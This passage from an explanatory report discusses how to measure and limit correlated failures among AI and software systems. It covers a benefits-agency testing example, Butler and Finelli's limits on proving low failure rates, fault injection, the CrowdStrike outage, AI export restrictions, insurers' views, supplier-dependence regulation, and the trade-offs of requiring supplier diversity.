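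Cloud computing is concentrated worldwide too. Three providers controlled about 70% of cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re (cash.ch, *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*).

Tracing shared components can show where two systems might fail together, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Kim and colleagues found that two models with no known connection gave nearly identical wrong answers. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing a pretrained model doesn't always make systems fail together more often.

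### Counting failures on the same cases

To measure how often both systems get the same claim wrong, the agency needs a random sample of claims and people who work out the right answers without seeing either system's decisions. It then runs both systems on every claim in the sample.

Suppose the sample has 20,000 claims, each system gets 199 wrong, and both are wrong on 64. If the systems failed independently, both would be wrong on only about two claims (199 × 199 / 20,000). Allowing for sampling error, the true rate at which both fail on the same claim is probably between 0.25% and 0.41%.

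The expected number of coincident failures depends on the baseline, since some claims are harder than others. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 claims involve irregular pay, and each system gets 160 of those wrong. If the systems fail independently on these claims, we would expect 160 × 160 / 400 = 64 coincident failures, as many as the agency found. The difficulty of irregular pay can therefore account for all of them, and buying a third system of the same kind would help little. If the systems had both been wrong on the same 120 of these claims, the agency would have reason to look for something else they share, such as a pretrained model or faulty records.

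Reading the shared failures can help identify their cause. If both systems produce the same wrong amount, they probably apply the same wrong rule or use the same wrong record. If the amounts differ, the systems more likely made separate mistakes on a difficult claim. The agency can check its guess by changing one thing and running the claims again. For example, if both systems give the right award once someone corrects the payroll record, the record caused the errors. If the errors remain, the agency could ask one supplier to try a different pretrained model and see whether the systems fail together less often.

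### Three hundred thousand claims

A test that finds no coincident failures only puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If both systems are wrong on a share q of all claims, the probability that n random claims include no coincident failure is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agency that finds none in n random claims can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

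The table shows how much work this takes if a caseworker needs 20 minutes to establish the right answer for each claim.

| Claims tested, with no coincident failure | Highest plausible rate | Hours of caseworkers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |

Reviewing the claims in the last row would occupy about 60 caseworkers for a year. If they found one coincident failure, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and the agency would need about 470,000 claims to support the same figure.

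Checking only the claims on which the systems disagree would save work but wouldn't help, because yes-or-no systems that are both wrong always agree.

The agency can measure joint failures with fewer claims if it deliberately chooses difficult ones. With 4,000 irregular-pay claims, it could estimate the joint failure rate within that group to within about one percentage point. A random sample would need 200,000 claims to include as many. The agency must weight the result by how common irregular pay is, and it still needs random claims to find kinds of difficult claims that nobody has thought of.

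Updates limit what an agency can learn from even a large test. If a supplier changes its model every month and the agency checks 3,000 claims a month, it never has more than 3,000 checked claims for the current version. Earlier results are relevant only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old ones.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft designers often need far lower failure rates than a benefits agency does. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate rates that low, either for one program or for several different ones.

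A system designed to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight should run for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for a single failure, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing faults as tests reveal them doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs from an earlier experiment to estimate how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be removed. They assumed that each program handled only one input a minute in normal use and that tests ran 1,000 times faster. Their estimates still ranged from 19 to 66 years.

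Multiplying the failure rates of several programs is valid only if the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each fails on one run in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that the vote fails during an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without that assumption, the same test results are consistent with a probability anywhere from zero to about 1%.

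Engineers would therefore have to measure coincident failures directly, but these can be too rare to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures happen once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably include none. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

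A better mathematical model of coincident failures would help only if someone could show that it holds at these very low rates, which would take even more testing. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence where programs fail often enough to observe, but they can't prove it where failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments also can't settle whether diverse programs or mathematical proofs of correctness are better at such low failure rates.

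The argument is sound for systems that engineers treat as black boxes, but testing is still useful to the housing agency because coincident failures on 0.3% of claims show up easily in a sample of 20,000. The argument does rule out a supplier's claim that two benefit systems fail together once in 100 million cases because each fails once in 10,000. A regulator should ask the supplier to test for coincident failures, and accept no joint failure rate lower than the test supports.

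### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers also use fault injection, which means introducing faults deliberately to learn how systems fail. The agency could add a duplicate payslip to the payroll reports for 500 test claims. The ombudsman's system is supposed to use only bank statements, so its estimates shouldn't change. If they do, payroll data must be reaching it by some route nobody listed.

The agency could also put a wrong rule into a copy of its own system and count how many of the resulting errors the ombudsman's system flags. If the ombudsman's system flags 45 out of 50, the best estimate is that it catches 90% of errors like these. Real faults may be harder to catch, because a team can only plant faults it has thought of, and a team that has never considered the four-weekly payday won't include it.

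The agency and the ombudsman could test the list of dependencies by blocking their test systems' connection to model M for an hour and seeing which systems stop. Some products automatically switch to a backup model, so the service stays up but the quality of its answers changes. To detect this, both offices should run the same claims before and during the test. Two products with different main models may share a backup, which would matter only when both main models were unavailable.

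A test on copies doesn't show whether staff can cope with a disruption. Zurich recommends that organisations find out whether they can keep critical activities going, override AI decisions or switch to an alternative during one. The agency could do this by processing real claims without the model for a day when no payments are due.

### An update and an export order

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost services on the same day. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows machines were affected, but important services depended on many of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many computers by hand.

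The outage shows what a list of dependencies can miss, even though AI didn't cause it. An agency that listed only the parts involved in deciding benefits would have left out its security software. Two entirely different systems for calculating benefits could have stopped together because the same security product protected both. Mac and Linux computers kept working, so running the second system on a different operating system would have helped.

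Zurich expects organisations to update the same systems at the same time more often, because AI finds software vulnerabilities faster, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026). The agency could update one system a day before the other, so that a bad update would not stop both. But the second system would remain open for another day to any attack the update was meant to block.

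Systems can also become unavailable when nothing is wrong with them. In June 2026, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government order barring foreign nationals from using them. It had released Fable widely only the week before. The Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026) calls the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

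Canadian prime minister Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong but it would be wrong not to diversify. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* that Carney compared the situation to the 2008 financial crisis and called for "redundancy and diversity". The warning fits his wider policy of making Canada less dependent on the United States.

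The order applied to one company's models, so a Canadian firm with a second American supplier could have switched to that supplier. A broader order might have cut off both. A public agency outside the United States should therefore record which government can restrict each product, as well as which company sells it.

### What insurers can see

An insurer may notice a shared weakness before its customers do, because it receives claims from many organisations. Zurich says that patterns could emerge across separate organisations through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits. A housing ombudsman is in a similar position if it hears complaints about the agency, the hardship fund and the charity. Each institution may see a complaint about four-weekly pay as an isolated mistake, but the ombudsman can see that all three complaints have the same cause.

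The Zurich study is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what has happened. Zurich commissioned the study, which is based on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 of them with its own executives, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often AI systems fail together or what this costs. The experiments on language models provide stronger evidence that products from different developers make the same mistakes.

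The study sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. The zone at the other extreme contains losses whose causes and scale nobody can determine in advance, and the study suggests governments may have to share the largest of these with insurers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a separate analysis by Martin Eling of St. Gallen, who also considers failures that hit many organisations at once much harder to insure.

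Insurance records are still a poor way to measure these failures. Allianz Commercial, another insurer, says that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify and that insurers may record the loss under another heading, such as cyber or product liability (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). Allianz also has a category for losses that AI did not start but made worse because an organisation relied on it without an adequate fallback. In one database, recorded incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025, but Eling warns that such increases partly reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting.

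Insurance prices and terms could provide an earlier signal. The Zurich study lists rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. In August 2026, though, insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies applied to AI, not adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

### Duties to report and duties to diversify

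Financial regulators have done more than most to address shared suppliers, partly because banks react to one another. Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics says in Swiss Re's *AI and supply chains open new pathways to systemic stress* (2026) that if institutions use similar models and act at machine speed, a containable shock could spread before anyone can respond.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services, which supervisors can inspect. Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier for other services. It must also have a plan for leaving the supplier. The Act allows firms to adopt a multi-supplier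 strategy but doesn't require one.

Combining the registers reveals dependence on shared suppliers, which no single firm can see. If 15 of 20 banks each report one contract with the same model developer, no bank has an unusual number of contracts, but the sector depends heavily on that developer. European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the sector. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brought those companies under direct European oversight.

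Britain has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates critical suppliers and the financial regulators set standards for them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers when a parliamentary committee reported on AI in finance a year later. The Treasury and the regulators replied to the committee in April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The rules make suppliers more resilient but don't require their customers to use different suppliers.

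In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets among the main risks from AI. The Board's recommendations are not binding.

Outside finance, the rules mostly help buyers obtain information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models and to publish a summary of the training data. British government departments must publish records about their important algorithmic tools, including who supplied them. In the United States, a 2025 White House memorandum tells federal agencies to avoid lock-in to one AI supplier. None of these rules prevents an agency from buying two products that use the same model.

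A duty to diversify would be much stricter. US nuclear regulators come closest to imposing one, since they expect a diverse backup unless a plant's operator can justify another form of protection. Creel and Hellman's proposal to stop one algorithm from dominating a sector would also require diversity, though not necessarily among pretrained models.

### The cost of forced diversity

The main objection to a duty to diversify is that some institutions would have to use worse systems. Suppose 30 councils each decide 10,000 benefit claims a year. The best system on the market gets 1% wrong, and the next two get 2% and 3% wrong. If every council uses the best system, they make 3,000 wrong decisions a year in total. If a rule limits each system to ten councils, they make 6,000.

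The rule reduces the damage from a single bad update. If an update makes a system wrong on an extra 20% of claims for a month, it causes 5,000 extra errors when all the councils use that system, but about 1,670 when ten do. But with three suppliers there are three chances of a bad update, so if each supplier is equally likely to release one, the expected number of extra errors is the same with or without the rule.

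The councils would therefore accept 3,000 more errors a year to make disasters smaller, without reducing the average harm from bad updates. That could still be worthwhile if large disasters are disproportionately harmful. If only ten councils were in trouble, the other 20 might lend them caseworkers, but none would have staff to spare if all 30 failed together. Claimants might also get temporary help from a neighbouring council.

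A regulator could reduce the number of extra errors by requiring diversity only among systems of similar quality. If the second and third systems got 1.2% and 1.5% of claims wrong, the rule would cause 700 a year instead of 3,000.

Requiring every council to be able to switch systems may be cheaper still. All 30 could use the best system while a second one, kept up to date with the law, processed a sample of their claims for comparison. If the councils noticed a bad update and switched within three days, the update would cause about 500 extra errors instead of 5,000. The second system, being slightly worse, would add a few more until the supplier fixed the main one. The councils would have to pay for a system they rarely rely on, and practise the switch often enough to know that it works.
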